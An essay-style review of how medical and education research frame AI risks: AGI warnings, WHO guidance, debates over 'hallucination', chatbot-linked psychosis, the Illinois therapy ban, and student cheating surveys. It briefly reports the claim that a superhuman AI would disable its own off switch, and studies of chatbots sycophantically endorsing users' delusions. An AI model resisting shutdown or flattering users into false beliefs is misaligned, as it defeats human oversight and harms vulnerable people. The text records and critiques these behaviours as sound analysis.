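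In the article's abstract, they call for a ban on certain types of AI and a moratorium on developing self-improving AGI, citing the precautionary principle, which favors acting against a serious danger before the evidence is complete. The press release's headline describes a broader proposal, a halt to AI research and development in general until governments regulate it. That would also stop work on programs that read X-rays, which the abstract does not ask for. The Irish Times calls the article an open letter in the headline of *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* (2023). The article was peer-reviewed, so reviewers had judged its arguments, but the press release labels it "Analysis; Opinion", and it was not a report of new findings.

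The article also covers errors in clinics. The Irish Times repeats the article's example of an AI-driven pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, which led to undertreatment. Ordinary pulse oximeters can make the same error without AI, so it is hard to tell from this example what AI adds to the problem.

### Physicians' campaigns against nuclear war

Doctors had campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades before anyone applied their arguments to AI. British doctors did so early in the Cold War through the Medical Association for the Prevention of War. Physicians for Social Responsibility followed in the United States in 1961, as AAFP's *Health Professionals Speak Out against the New Nuclear Arms Race* recounts. Kellis (2025), in *Existential Health Care Ethics*, credits the Nobel Prize-winning campaign of International Physicians for the Prevention of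 Nuclear War (IPPNW) with helping to halt the Cold War arms race. By 1991 there were already calls for IPPNW to address all threats to global security.

The 2023 article's passage on weapons has a direct predecessor in *Lethal autonomous weapons* (Javorsky, 2019). This *BMJ* article, which had a coauthor from IPPNW, appealed to medicine's long history of opposing lethal weapons.

Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023) reported that Federspiel's group compared AI to nuclear weapons in the 1980s. The comparison works better for autonomous weapons than for AGI. Campaigners against nuclear war could describe what a bomb does to a city and its hospitals. In Hiroshima, the bomb killed 90 percent of health professionals instantly, according to AAFP. No doctor can give a comparable description of an AGI catastrophe. But doctors also warned about all-out nuclear war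 even though one had never happened.

IPPNW's *Nuclear Weapons and AI* raises a narrower concern, that automation will replace the people who, on several past occasions, disregarded a protocol or order that called for a nuclear strike. Past near misses support this concern, which does not depend on AGI or on a machine having hostile intentions. PSR's *Three key misconceptions in the debate about AI and existential risk* (2024) goes further, arguing that anyone who accepts that AI might be an existential threat should want society to make it a priority. This argument is incomplete, because priorities also depend on how likely a threat is and what anyone can do about it.

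### Replies and later citations

The closest thing to a reply came from five bioethicists who criticized existential-risk warnings in general. *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a blog post by Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), argues that such warnings sell "too well", making false outputs, lost privacy and biased algorithms look trivial next to annihilation. It urges ethicists to start with the power of large technology companies and to listen to communities that AI already harms. The post does not mention Federspiel's group, which also criticizes corporate power and describes four threats, three of them from narrow AI. The full paper, Jecker (2024), is milder and concludes that existential risk deserves serious attention alongside other urgent problems.

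Some later authors cite the 2023 article by Federspiel's group for its less dramatic points. *Research on artificial intelligence, machine and deep learning in medicine* (Klingelhöfer, Braun and colleagues, 2025) comes from Goethe University Frankfurt, outside the English-speaking world. It opens with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, but cites the 2023 article on the lack of binding rules and the need for public debate. Its introduction also lists manipulation and control, autonomous weapons, and job losses in the same order as the 2023 article, while citing other works for the last two. Klingelhöfer's group had evidently read the article, so its framing may have spread further than the citations show, although many other writers name the same dangers.

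*Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025) argues that AGI threatens public health and human survival, and notes that current AI systems receive far more attention. In an earlier essay for BJGP Life, Armitage wrote that a superhuman intelligence would "almost certainly" disable its own off switch to stop people from thwarting its goals. This claim is too strong, because the usual argument for power-seeking depends on the system having goals and on its developers failing to prevent such behavior.

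Health writing can also distort numbers from the specialist debate. *Artificial intelligence challenges in the face of biological threats* presents Toby Ord's estimate as a 16.67 percent "imminent probability" of existential catastrophe. Ord's estimate was a rough one in six over the next hundred years, so the decimals imply too much precision and "imminent" is misleading.

Doctors who write about extinction do not always discuss AI. Kellis's editorial introduced an August 2025 issue of the AMA Journal of Ethics on human extinction and health care, with articles on subjects such as infectious disease and virtue ethics. The editorial discusses nuclear war, the environment and eugenics, but never mentions AI by name. Kellis uses moralized framing against some longtermists and existential-risk scholars, accusing them of work that perpetuates inequality, neocolonialism and harmful eugenics, and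 urges health care to oppose these harms "unequivocally".

### What most medical articles on AI discuss

Gande, Gould and Ganti (2024), in *Bibliometric analysis of ChatGPT in medicine*, searched Web of Science for "ChatGPT" in publications from January to September 2023 and analysed 786 English-language articles from medical fields. The United States accounted for 38.1 percent of the articles, India for 15.5 percent and China for 7.0 percent. The figure for China is doubtful because the paper ranks England below China despite giving England 7.5 percent, and later gives China 9.8 percent. The most common keyword was "patient", at 16.7 percent, followed by "research" and "performance", while "ethic" stood at only 1.8 percent. The journal *Cureus* published 11.8 percent of the articles, perhaps because it had issued a call for papers involving ChatGPT.

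The literature has grown considerably since then. *Mapping the generative era* (Peng, Tuo and colleagues, 2026) found 2,226 English-language articles and reviews on language models in healthcare published up to the end of 2025. The United States contributed to 967 of them, China to 317, Germany to 205, Turkey to 201 and England to 152. India is not in the top five, so its share must be below 7 percent, although the two studies selected their journals differently.

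The articles focus mainly on accuracy and clinical use. The ten most cited include work on comparing chatbots with physicians, summarizing clinical texts and simplifying radiology reports. Only one of the ten names a threat to public health in its title, an "infodemic", or flood of false information. Peng and colleagues complain that researchers measure accuracy but pay little attention to fairness, toxic output or uncertainty. Their keyword counts are less reliable than their other results. They counted each keyword only once per article, yet they report 757 occurrences of "artificial intelligence" in a subset of 475 articles, the same number as in the whole collection.

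The surgical articles on their list often compare chatbots with trainee doctors, a mild form of anthropomorphic framing. One title declares ChatGPT "equivalent to first-year plastic surgery residents", but the comparison concerns an exam, not the practical skills a resident needs in an operating room.

Warnings of catastrophe are evidently rare in this literature, but neither study counted them. Both used search terms such as "ChatGPT", which do not appear in the title or abstract of the article by Federspiel's group, so they would probably have missed it. Peng and colleagues also excluded editorials and letters, where a doctor might well publish a warning. Still, the most cited articles give little reason to think that talk of extinction has displaced other problems from medical journals, whatever its effect on newspapers and donors. The focus on measuring accuracy is more likely to have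 displaced discussion of bias and fairness in these journals.

### Countries missing from the research

The study from Frankfurt covers medical AI more broadly, with 29,192 research articles published up to 2022. The United States contributed to 9,707 articles and China to 7,410, including 1,054 joint articles, so more than half had an author in at least one of these two countries. The United Kingdom came third with 2,287. Although the paper opens with extinction, the most common medical terms in the titles of the articles it surveyed were about imaging and cancer.

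Klingelhöfer and colleagues found that research output rises with national income and that the Global South is underrepresented. They name Pakistan, Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia as poorer countries with promising output. They discuss the output of only three African countries, Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa, and of no Latin American country. Researchers in those three countries depended heavily on partners abroad. About 90 percent of Ethiopia's articles had international coauthors, compared with 26 percent of China's. Foreign partners may therefore have strongly influenced which dangers the research considered.

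The poorest countries are almost absent from the analysis, which calculates output relative to population and national income only for countries with at least 30 articles. This threshold avoids misleading ratios but leaves out the countries with the least research. Web of Science also omits many Chinese-language medical journals, so the analysis misses much of any Chinese debate about topics such as AI companions.

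### The World Health Organization's guidance

Medical warnings could reach governments through the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) gives member states non-binding advice on large multimodal models, which can take in text, images and other data. According to Gavi, when WHO presented the guidance, its chief scientist, Jeremy Farrar, said that generative AI could improve health care only if those responsible "identify and fully account for the associated risks". His statement weighs harms against benefits and does not call for a moratorium.

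The executive summary lists many harms. A model may give doctors false answers or reproduce biases in its training data, and doctors may trust it too much and lose skills. Patients who consult a model risk manipulation and a loss of privacy. Health systems may come to depend on models that nobody maintains, or suffer cyberattacks. Broader concerns include the dominance of large technology companies, the use of energy and water, and a loss of human authority over knowledge. AuntMinnie's *WHO* reports an example of harm to poorer countries, in which a model that advises a health ministry might recommend treatment suited only to a rich country. The executive summary puts the psychiatric term "hallucinate" in quotation marks.

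The summary's account of the risks does not mention extinction, AGI or loss of control over AI. It does mention job losses and manipulation, but these concerns are so common that the overlap with the 2023 article is no evidence of influence. The summary cites only WHO's own 2021 guidance when describing the background and the risks.

The acknowledgments contain better evidence. They list none of the five authors from 2023 among the experts, reviewers or contributors. But they do list three people who together wrote a 2023 article in *JAMA* on regulating the medical use of ChatGPT: Effy Vayena, who co-chaired the expert group, Timo Minssen, who was a member, and I. Glenn Cohen, who was an external reviewer. These roles prove that the three had access, but not that any of them changed the text. Four Stanford researchers influenced the guidance more directly by drafting its box on children's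 use of the models.

The expert group also included Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Zeng may never have raised extinction with the group, or may have raised it and failed to persuade the others.

Federspiel and colleagues wanted governments to prohibit certain types of AI, and they criticized China's Social Credit System. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some forms of social scoring and manipulative AI, but their article did not prompt those bans. The European Commission had already proposed them in April 2021, two years before the article appeared.

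Policy may also influence what scholars write about. Li, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Stakeholder experience with artificial intelligence in healthcare*, partly attribute the growth in research on how patients and staff experience medical AI to the WHO guidance and the AI Act. In their Web of Science records, the share containing terms such as "ethics", "regulation", "trust" or "privacy" rose from 32 percent in 2024 to 41 percent in 2025. The spread of chatbots could explain the increase just as well. Because "trust" was also one of their search terms, both percentages are probably higher than in medical AI research generally.

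## Psychiatric words for AI risk: hallucination and AI psychosis

Two of the best-known terms for the dangers of AI come from psychiatry. "Hallucination", the usual word for a false statement produced by a language model, attributes a symptom to the machine. "AI psychosis" refers to delusions (firmly held false beliefs) in people who talk to chatbots. In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard criticized the term "hallucination" and predicted the problem that journalists later called "AI psychosis".

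### How "hallucination" reached medicine

Computer scientists first used "hallucination" to describe a useful process. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, trace an early use to 2000, when it described programs that sharpened blurry images by generating extra pixels. According to *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, researchers saw the invented detail as an advantage because face-recognition systems needed detailed pictures and often had only poor ones. Later researchers applied the word to errors, such as when an image-captioning program reported objects that weren't in the picture. The term then spread to language programs, including translation systems that produced fluent sentences unrelated to the original.

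Maleki and colleagues also reviewed how papers define the term. They searched 14 databases for work from January 2013 to October 1, 2023, and found 3,753 records, of which 333 contained an original or borrowed definition. They found hardly any definitions outside computer science before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so medical researchers seem to have adopted the word when they began working with chatbots.

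Definitions of hallucination conflict. For translation alone, the review found the definitions "fluent but irrelevant", "fluent but inadequate" and "abnormal and unrelated". In work on summaries, a hallucination is anything inconsistent with the source document, while other papers use the word for any factual error. If a program summarizing a patient's record adds a correct fact about diabetes that the record doesn't contain, some of these definitions would count that as a hallucination and others would not, so error rates from different papers may not be comparable.

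The figure of 333 is probably somewhat too high because PubMed and MEDLINE largely overlap and the description of the method doesn't mention removing duplicates. The review also excluded papers in other languages and used ChatGPT to extract the key points of the definitions, a questionable choice because ChatGPT can itself produce the kind of false statements being studied. But a more recent report, *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, supports the main finding that there is no universally accepted definition.

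### The psychiatrists' objection

Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo, who directs Aarhus University's Center for Humanities Computing, published their objection to the word "hallucination" in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. Maleki and colleagues summarize two of the pair's arguments. The first is that a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus, but a language model perceives nothing, and its errors come from its data and prompts. The second is that the word stigmatizes patients by associating AI's faults with a symptom of mental illness, particularly schizophrenia. The center's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin* adds that Østergaard and Nielbo asked GPT-3.5 for advice on alternatives and suggested more specific labels, such as "non sequitur" and "hasty generalization".

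The first argument is correct but not decisive, because a metaphor doesn't have to match in every respect. People use the term "computer virus" without thinking the program is alive. "Hallucination" is misleading in a different way, because it implies that the system normally perceives the world accurately and only occasionally misperceives it. A language model produces true and false sentences by the same process, so a doctor can't rely on any sign of disturbance to tell them apart.

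The second argument is a prediction about how readers will react, and an experiment could test it by comparing attitudes toward patients between people who read "hallucination" and people who read "false answer". University of Potsdam's *Towards a critical examination of the term hallucination* (2025) reports that Annette Gerstenberg, who traced the word's history, also considers its use for AI misleading and potentially stigmatizing. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, prefer "AI misinformation", but they worry about stigma for "AI systems" as well as for patients. Software can't suffer from stigma, so the worry about AI systems treats software as a person, even though it is part of an objection to a human-like metaphor.

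### Confabulation, fabrication and bullshit

Each proposed replacement for "hallucination" suggests a different cause and a different person to blame. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, recommend "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing a false memory without meaning to deceive. People with dementia or brain injuries sometimes do this without realizing they are wrong. The word suggests an innocent gap in knowledge, for which nobody is to blame. Smith and colleagues compare a language model to the left half of a brain whose right half is damaged, with human oversight supplying the missing judgment. This comparison makes the doctor who checks the output responsible for catching errors and leaves out the company that sold the program.

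They say one advantage of "confabulation" is that it does not imply consciousness. That is doubtful, since their own definition refers to memory and intention. The word also comes from a symptom of real patients, as Maleki and colleagues point out, so it does not avoid the problem of stigma. It also already has a second, narrower technical meaning, described in the nuclear medicine report, of a false output that changes unpredictably when someone repeats the same input.

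In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026), de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues class a chatbot's invented facts as confabulations. They think "hallucination" better fits speech-recognition programs, which take in sound and sometimes transcribe words that nobody spoke, especially during silence or background noise. They stress that the resemblance to human hallucination is only in behavior and that the program hears nothing. When a chatbot repeats an error from its training data, they treat this as a separate case and call the chatbot misinformed. These distinctions are useful in practice because a clearer recording can help with transcription errors but not with errors in the training data.

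"Fabrication" sounds more like an accusation. Emsley's *ChatGPT* (2023), published in the journal *Schizophrenia*, has "fabrications and falsifications" in its full title. In research ethics, those words name two kinds of scientific fraud. They would fit a scientist who knowingly submits invented references, but they suggest an intention to deceive, and a chatbot can make ordinary errors without one. Maleki and colleagues nevertheless recommend "fact fabrication" as a term without negative connotations, which is hard to accept given its association with fraud.

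Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t Hallucinating. It’s Bullshitting* (2023) considers "confabulation" a better term than "hallucination" but prefers "bullshit", which philosophers use for speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. A version of the essay in The Wire Science argues that false outputs result from design decisions, not malfunctions, because a system built to give plausible replies will guess when its data run out. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater later defended the same word in a paper in *Ethics and Information Technology*, which Dolan (2024) covered in *Scholars*.

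Not caring is a human attitude too, so this term is at least as anthropomorphic as "hallucination". It usefully directs blame toward the company that chose the design, but it fits some systems better than others, since developers can build a chatbot that looks up sources and cites them. When a doctor only needs to report what went wrong, "the program cited an article that does not exist" is clearer than any of these words and assumes nothing about the cause.

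### From a hypothesis to case reports

*ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) recounts the warning in Østergaard's other 2023 editorial that chatbots could push vulnerable users into psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. Østergaard reasoned that a chatbot feels like a real person even to users who know it isn't one, and that this contradiction might feed delusions in people prone to them.

More recent articles emphasize sycophancy more, meaning the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Patients have long believed that the radio or television was sending them messages, but Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, note that books and films, unlike chatbots, do not answer back. A therapist tries to acknowledge a patient's distress without endorsing the delusion, whereas a chatbot may endorse it. Researchers tested this by giving 79 statements typical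 of psychotic symptoms, such as suspicion and grandiosity, to three versions of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*, in Psychiatric News, presents the result as evidence that ChatGPT reinforces such thinking. The test measured how ChatGPT responds, not whether anyone becomes ill, and the result may not hold for newer models.

Østergaard's group looked for harm from chatbots in the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. They searched for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", which turned up 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers assessed the notes independently, and the group found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their condition worse. Delusions were the main problem in 11 of these cases. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently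 constructive ways, for example for company.

Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the 38 patients, 0.07 percent of the total, do not give a rate of harm. The records also can't show what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not demonstrated a causal link. Østergaard told the university that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That is a sensible caution for doctors to pass on, even though the study does not prove that chatbots cause psychosis.

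Individual case reports give more detail, but most have other possible explanations:

- Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs had set off his mania.
- Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine madness*, also report a case that coincided with a psychosis caused by drugs or other substances.
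- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also arrived at the hospital with a mild fever after a week of total insomnia.
- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who began spending most evenings with a chatbot after doctors had already diagnosed psychosis. The chatbot may have hindered his treatment, but this escalation cannot explain how the illness began.

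A better candidate for a chatbot-induced illness is the case of a man who developed mania and delusions. He had no history of physical illness or drug use, and he had no symptoms seven months after leaving the hospital. Even so, he might have become ill without the chatbot. A review of the evidence, *Characterizing the spiral*, concludes that no reported case establishes that a chatbot caused delusions.

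### Disorder, trigger or media phrase

Kumari and Otermans write in *Chatbot psychosis* (*British Journal of Psychiatry*, 2026) that the phenomenon is "no longer just a hypothesis", but they acknowledge that no diagnostic system recognizes it and that nobody has measured how common it is. Carlbring and Andersson see it as a familiar illness in a contemporary form. The psychiatrist John Torous treats the term as a media label. He told the *Harvard Gazette* that he had expected a wave of such patients in his clinic, but it never came (*What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*, 2026).

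Torous and two coauthors propose asking what role the chatbot played. As a catalyst, it sets off psychosis in someone with no history of it. As an amplifier, it worsens an existing illness, for example by keeping a patient up all night. As a co-author, it helps develop a story that leads the user to take risks. As an object, it becomes the subject of the delusion, as when someone believes it has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away might help the patient who isn't sleeping, but a person in the early stages of schizophrenia would probably still develop the illness.

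These researchers disagree less than the headlines suggest. They all accept that a chatbot can worsen delusions, and none claims to have discovered a new disorder. The open question is how often chatbots act as a catalyst. Torous thinks this is very rare, based on what doctors see in clinics and emergency departments. That is good evidence against an epidemic, but so many people use chatbots that even a very rare effect could harm thousands without doctors at any one clinic noticing.

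The press has given a more dramatic impression. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) analyzed 71 news articles about 36 cases of alleged psychiatric harm. Only one of the 61 articles with complete coding relied mainly on police or medical documents, and only four of the 71 mentioned another possible explanation for the harm. The most common outcome was death by suicide, in 35 of the 61. The abstract calls these 61 "cases", but there were only 36 cases, so they must be articles, some of them about the same death.

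Forty-five of the 61 articles attributed the harm primarily to the AI system's behavior, and only eight to the company or its design choices. But many of the articles also covered lawsuits against companies, so blaming a chatbot's behavior does not necessarily excuse its maker.

### Experiments on human-like wording

Critics of the term "hallucination" assume that human-like words affect what readers believe. Testing this assumption requires an experiment with readers, because tools such as AnthroScore measure only the wording. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie and Druga (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, with or without human-like language. Overall, the human-like descriptions did not make people more likely to trust a product. Trust seemed to depend more on the combination of product type and the kind of human-like wording.

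*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tested a wider range of opinions. The researchers analyzed responses from 815 English speakers in the United States, 718 of whom read articles about language models or recommendation systems in one of two versions. One version stated that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The remaining 97 read unedited warnings about catastrophic risks from AI. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions on topics such as loss of control, job losses and responsibility for harm caused by AI systems.

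The team analyzed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. When the team combined the results for the two technologies, 12 of the 13 outcomes favored no effect of human-like wording. The other, on whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. Human-like wording did not noticeably change how much responsibility readers assigned to the user, the developer or the AI system. This counts against the idea that a few human-like verbs can stop readers from blaming companies.

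The warnings, however, made people more negative about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of 147,324. They also reduced confidence in safety testing, with a factor of about 37. The second result is less secure because the questions about testing differed before and after reading, and the analysis did not compare this group with people who had read something else. The paper also claims strong evidence that the warnings led people to use more human-like language in their own writing, but it reports a factor of only 2.671 for this and describes a slightly larger factor of 2.893 as weak.

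Neither experiment settles the dispute over "hallucination". They did not test that word separately or measure attitudes toward people with psychosis, and they recorded opinions, not behavior such as relying on a chatbot's medical advice. The experiment that included the warnings also covered only one reading session, so years of exposure could still have an effect. Reading about a model that "thinks" is also very different from spending months with a chatbot that says it loves the user, so these results give no reason to reject Carlbring and Andersson's recommendation to remove chatbot cues that suggest feelings or intentions.

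### The Illinois law on AI therapy

In August 2025, Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which prohibits AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions but lets licensed professionals use it for administrative and supporting tasks. Nevada had acted first, and fines in Illinois can reach $10,000 per use, according to *Illinois follows Nevada, prohibiting certain uses of chatbots*.

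News reports and lobbying by mental health professionals are the documented influences on the Illinois law. The lawyers Silverboard and Santana (2025), in *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy*, write that legislators were responding at least partly to recent stories about therapy chatbots that gave inaccurate or harmful recommendations. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reported that mental health professionals had pushed for regulation. They had an economic interest as well as a medical one, as a statement quoted in Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) lists protecting the jobs of qualified providers among the law's aims.

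The law's wording also suggests that the psychiatric literature did not influence it. *An Illinois AI therapy ban* (levon003, 2025) quotes the law's stated purpose, which is to ensure that "qualified, licensed, or certified professionals" deliver therapy. This is the language of professional licensing, and it uses neither "hallucination" nor "psychosis". Most of the psychiatric literature also came too late to influence the law. The governor signed it before any of the four listed case reports appeared, although Østergaard's editorials were already two years old. The literature's influence remains unproven, but testimony or committee records might still show that a legislator relied on one of the editorials.

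The law also covers a different kind of product from the one in most reports of AI psychosis. In the news articles that Chung and colleagues studied, the chatbot most often acted as a friend or companion (39 articles) or as a romantic or sexual partner (12), and it resembled a therapist in only one. A ban on offering therapy would probably not have applied to most of those conversations.

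## Cheating and lost thinking in education research

For decades before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, education scholars who wrote about AI worried more that software would take over teachers' judgment than that students would cheat. Since then, the more prominent fears have been that students will submit AI's work as their own and that they will lose the ability to think without AI.

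### Higher education journals before ChatGPT

For *Discourses of artificial intelligence in higher education* (2022), Bearman, Ryan and Ajjawi searched ten leading journals for articles published up to November 2020 that contained the phrase "artificial intelligence". They found 92 and kept the 29 that engaged meaningfully with the term. Fourteen of these dated from 2020 and four from the 1980s. Only ten had AI as a main subject, and only five discussed or offered a definition of it.

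They then applied the linguist James Paul Gee's form of discourse analysis. They looked at what AI meant in each passage, how the passage portrayed universities, teachers and students, which other texts it echoed, what ideal world it assumed, and which debates it joined. They identified two "Discourses", Gee's term for uses of language that carry beliefs and values.

Bearman and colleagues call one discourse the "Discourse of imperative response". It presents AI as an enormous change that universities must respond to in order to survive, though the articles differ on what the response should be. Moscardini and colleagues foresaw a "Digital Athens" in which people with more leisure would study in order to live meaningfully. Williamson and colleagues wanted academics and students to resist, starting by restating the public good that universities serve. Bearman and colleagues complain that the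 articles are unclear about both the change and the right response.

The Discourse of altering authority concerns who makes the decisions in teaching. In 1986 Knapper looked forward to programs that would learn about a student and adapt as a good instructor does. By 2020 Williamson and colleagues were warning that data systems deprive teachers of professional judgment, and others saw power passing to the companies behind the software. Many authors expected students to gain authority, so teachers losing it is only one version of this Discourse. Some authors, themselves academics, treated tutors and administrators as replaceable but expected universities to keep their expert academics.

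Downes (2022), in a blog post about the review, mocked its reliance on "the most prominent" journals. The choice narrowed the range of voices, since 26 of the 29 articles came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada or Ireland. Most of the articles were also barely about AI, so the two Discourses may simply describe how academics talk about new technology. Bearman and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the contrasts they found between utopia and dystopia, and between human and machine, apply to technology in higher education generally.

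Neither Discourse is about cheating. One likely reason is that in 2020 AI was mainly something universities used on students. The review's introduction mentions essay-grading programs and facial recognition that monitors online exams for cheating.

### The turn to integrity

Since ChatGPT's release, authors have continued to describe AI as something education is forced to respond to, but some now apply this language to academic honesty. Bertram Gallant, Davis and Khan (2026), in *Academic Integrity in the Age of AI*, write that generative AI has "rapidly and universally disrupted" teaching, learning and assessment with integrity. They also describe a fictional university in 2045, which they say will come about if institutions keep adding technology to a 20th-century model of education.

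Other scholars question this alarm. In *Don't believe the hype*, Ismail (2025), writing in Singapore, set out to refute eight myths that shape how higher education discusses AI. In *From cognitive outsourcing to reallocation*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied unsupervised assessments from universities in Japan, mainland China and Hong Kong. "Reallocation" is less accusatory than "outsourcing" because it suggests that a student who lets a chatbot fix the grammar may spend the saved effort on the argument.

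Some American educators direct their moral criticism at schools rather than students. CoSN's *Beyond Cheatbots*, a study with 12 high school students and 16 writing teachers, raises the concern that poorly funded schools would rely on bans and punishment while richer ones taught students to use AI well. One teacher called the punitive approach "abstinence-only".

*When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026), from Challenge Success, a nonprofit affiliated with Stanford's education school, treats cheating as a symptom of overwork, boredom and distant teachers. The nonprofit even sees some value in asking a friend for forbidden help, because the student risks rejection and the friend learns by explaining. This framing is still moralized, but its concern is that students lose a human bond.

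Teachers' authority now depends on whether they can prove who wrote a student's work. Igor Chirikov, who studies higher education at UC Berkeley, told Kapoor that teachers may spend far longer trying to prove AI use than plagiarism, where the evidence is easier to collect. A teacher who cannot tell who wrote an essay can hardly vouch for the student's ability, even if the student did nothing wrong.

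### Student conduct before and after ChatGPT

Surveys of American high school students give little support to the idea that ChatGPT made them less honest. According to Stanford Graduate School of Education, 60 to 70 percent of students had for years reported cheating at least once in the previous month, and the share stayed about the same or fell slightly in 2023. *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024) compared three high schools before and after ChatGPT's release, and *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026) surveyed 4,354 students at six schools. Neither found much change in overall cheating.

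Three later rounds of surveys by Challenge Success, from early 2024 to fall 2025, suggest that some students have changed how they cheat. Unauthorized use of chatbots rose slightly, while copying homework and working together against instructions became less common. The organization wonders whether students are turning to AI for help they used to get from friends. That is possible, but the third round covered only the fall and surveyed 6,499 students, down from 22,460 in the second, so differences between the samples could explain small shifts.

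*60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now ‘Normal’* (Small, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 1,458 teenagers, nearly 60 percent of whom said students at their school cheat with chatbots "very often" or "somewhat often". This is consistent with the other surveys, because a few well-known cheats can make cheating seem common across a whole school.

Students may also hide their own cheating, so Newton (2025) used a list experiment in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* The participants were British undergraduates in their second year or later. One group saw six harmless statements, such as "I wear glasses or contact lenses for reading", and reported how many were true of them, but not which ones. Another group did the same with a seventh statement added, that they had cheated with AI in the past 12 months. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates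 the share who cheated. If the averages were 2.40 and 2.62, for example, the estimate would be 22 percent.

Newton's actual estimate was that 21.9 percent of students had cheated, while only 8.9 percent admitted it when asked directly. The standard error is 6.5 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 35 percent, and the bottom of that range is close to the share who admitted cheating. A similar study in Vietnam found 23.7 and 9.6 percent, which makes the gap more likely to be real. Newton's extrapolation to almost 650,000 cheating students in the UK is much less reliable, because it applies the estimate to first-year students and postgraduates, whom the survey left out.

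The students disagreed about what counts as cheating. One had ChatGPT write an essay plan and said this was not cheating. Another, who is dyslexic, had AI turn research notes into a first draft and said this was cheating. Of the students Newton asked directly, 9.4 percent had used AI but did not know whether they had cheated. Yet 85 percent of all 1,484 students said they knew their university's rules. Accusing students of dishonesty assumes they knew they were cheating, and some of these students evidently did not know.

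Chirikov and colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 American research universities in spring 2024 and published the results in *Science* in May 2026. At least 9 percent of those who used AI had cheated with it. The rate was 26 percent among daily users and 7 percent among monthly users, though Chirikov warns that students inclined to cheat may use AI more. In *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse*, Chan and Brownell (2026) object that the survey asked only about submitting AI-generated content as one's own. A biology student who asks a chatbot for the answer to a multiple-choice question might truthfully say no, which could explain why only 5 percent of biology students reported cheating. They also consider data from 2024 obsolete for policy, but researchers need data from several years, including 2024, to judge what changed after ChatGPT.

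Disciplinary records from British universities show a similar change in how students cheat. The Guardian's *Revealed* describes freedom-of-information requests to 155 universities, of which 131 supplied some data. Proven plagiarism fell from 19 cases per 1,000 students in 2019–20 to 15.2 in 2023–24. Proven AI cases rose from 1.6 per 1,000 in 2022–23 to 5.1 in 2023–24, according to NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI*. Plagiarism and AI cases together came to about 20 per 1,000 in 2023–24, slightly more than plagiarism alone in 2019–20.

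These records are a poor measure of how many students cheat. Newton's estimate for the same academic year is more than 40 times the rate of proven AI cases, partly because AI use is hard to prove and partly because some students count things as cheating that a university might allow. The records are also incomplete. The University of East Anglia said in *FOI_25-271 Academic misconduct by category and policies on Artificial Intelligence* that it could not separate AI cases from other misconduct without reading each file by hand.

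Records of student activity on a learning platform suggest a much larger change than the surveys do. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3.2 million interactions from 2015 to 2025 on ALEKS, a math platform. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 percent relative to graph problems. The relative drop was 31.3 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade.

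A separate set of placement tests supports AI as the explanation. After ChatGPT was released, students answered word problems faster on unsupervised tests but not on supervised ones. The study does not measure dishonesty, because nobody recorded which students used AI, and asking a chatbot about a practice problem may not break any rules. Such permitted use could also explain why study habits changed so much while admitted cheating stayed level.

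### Experiments on learning

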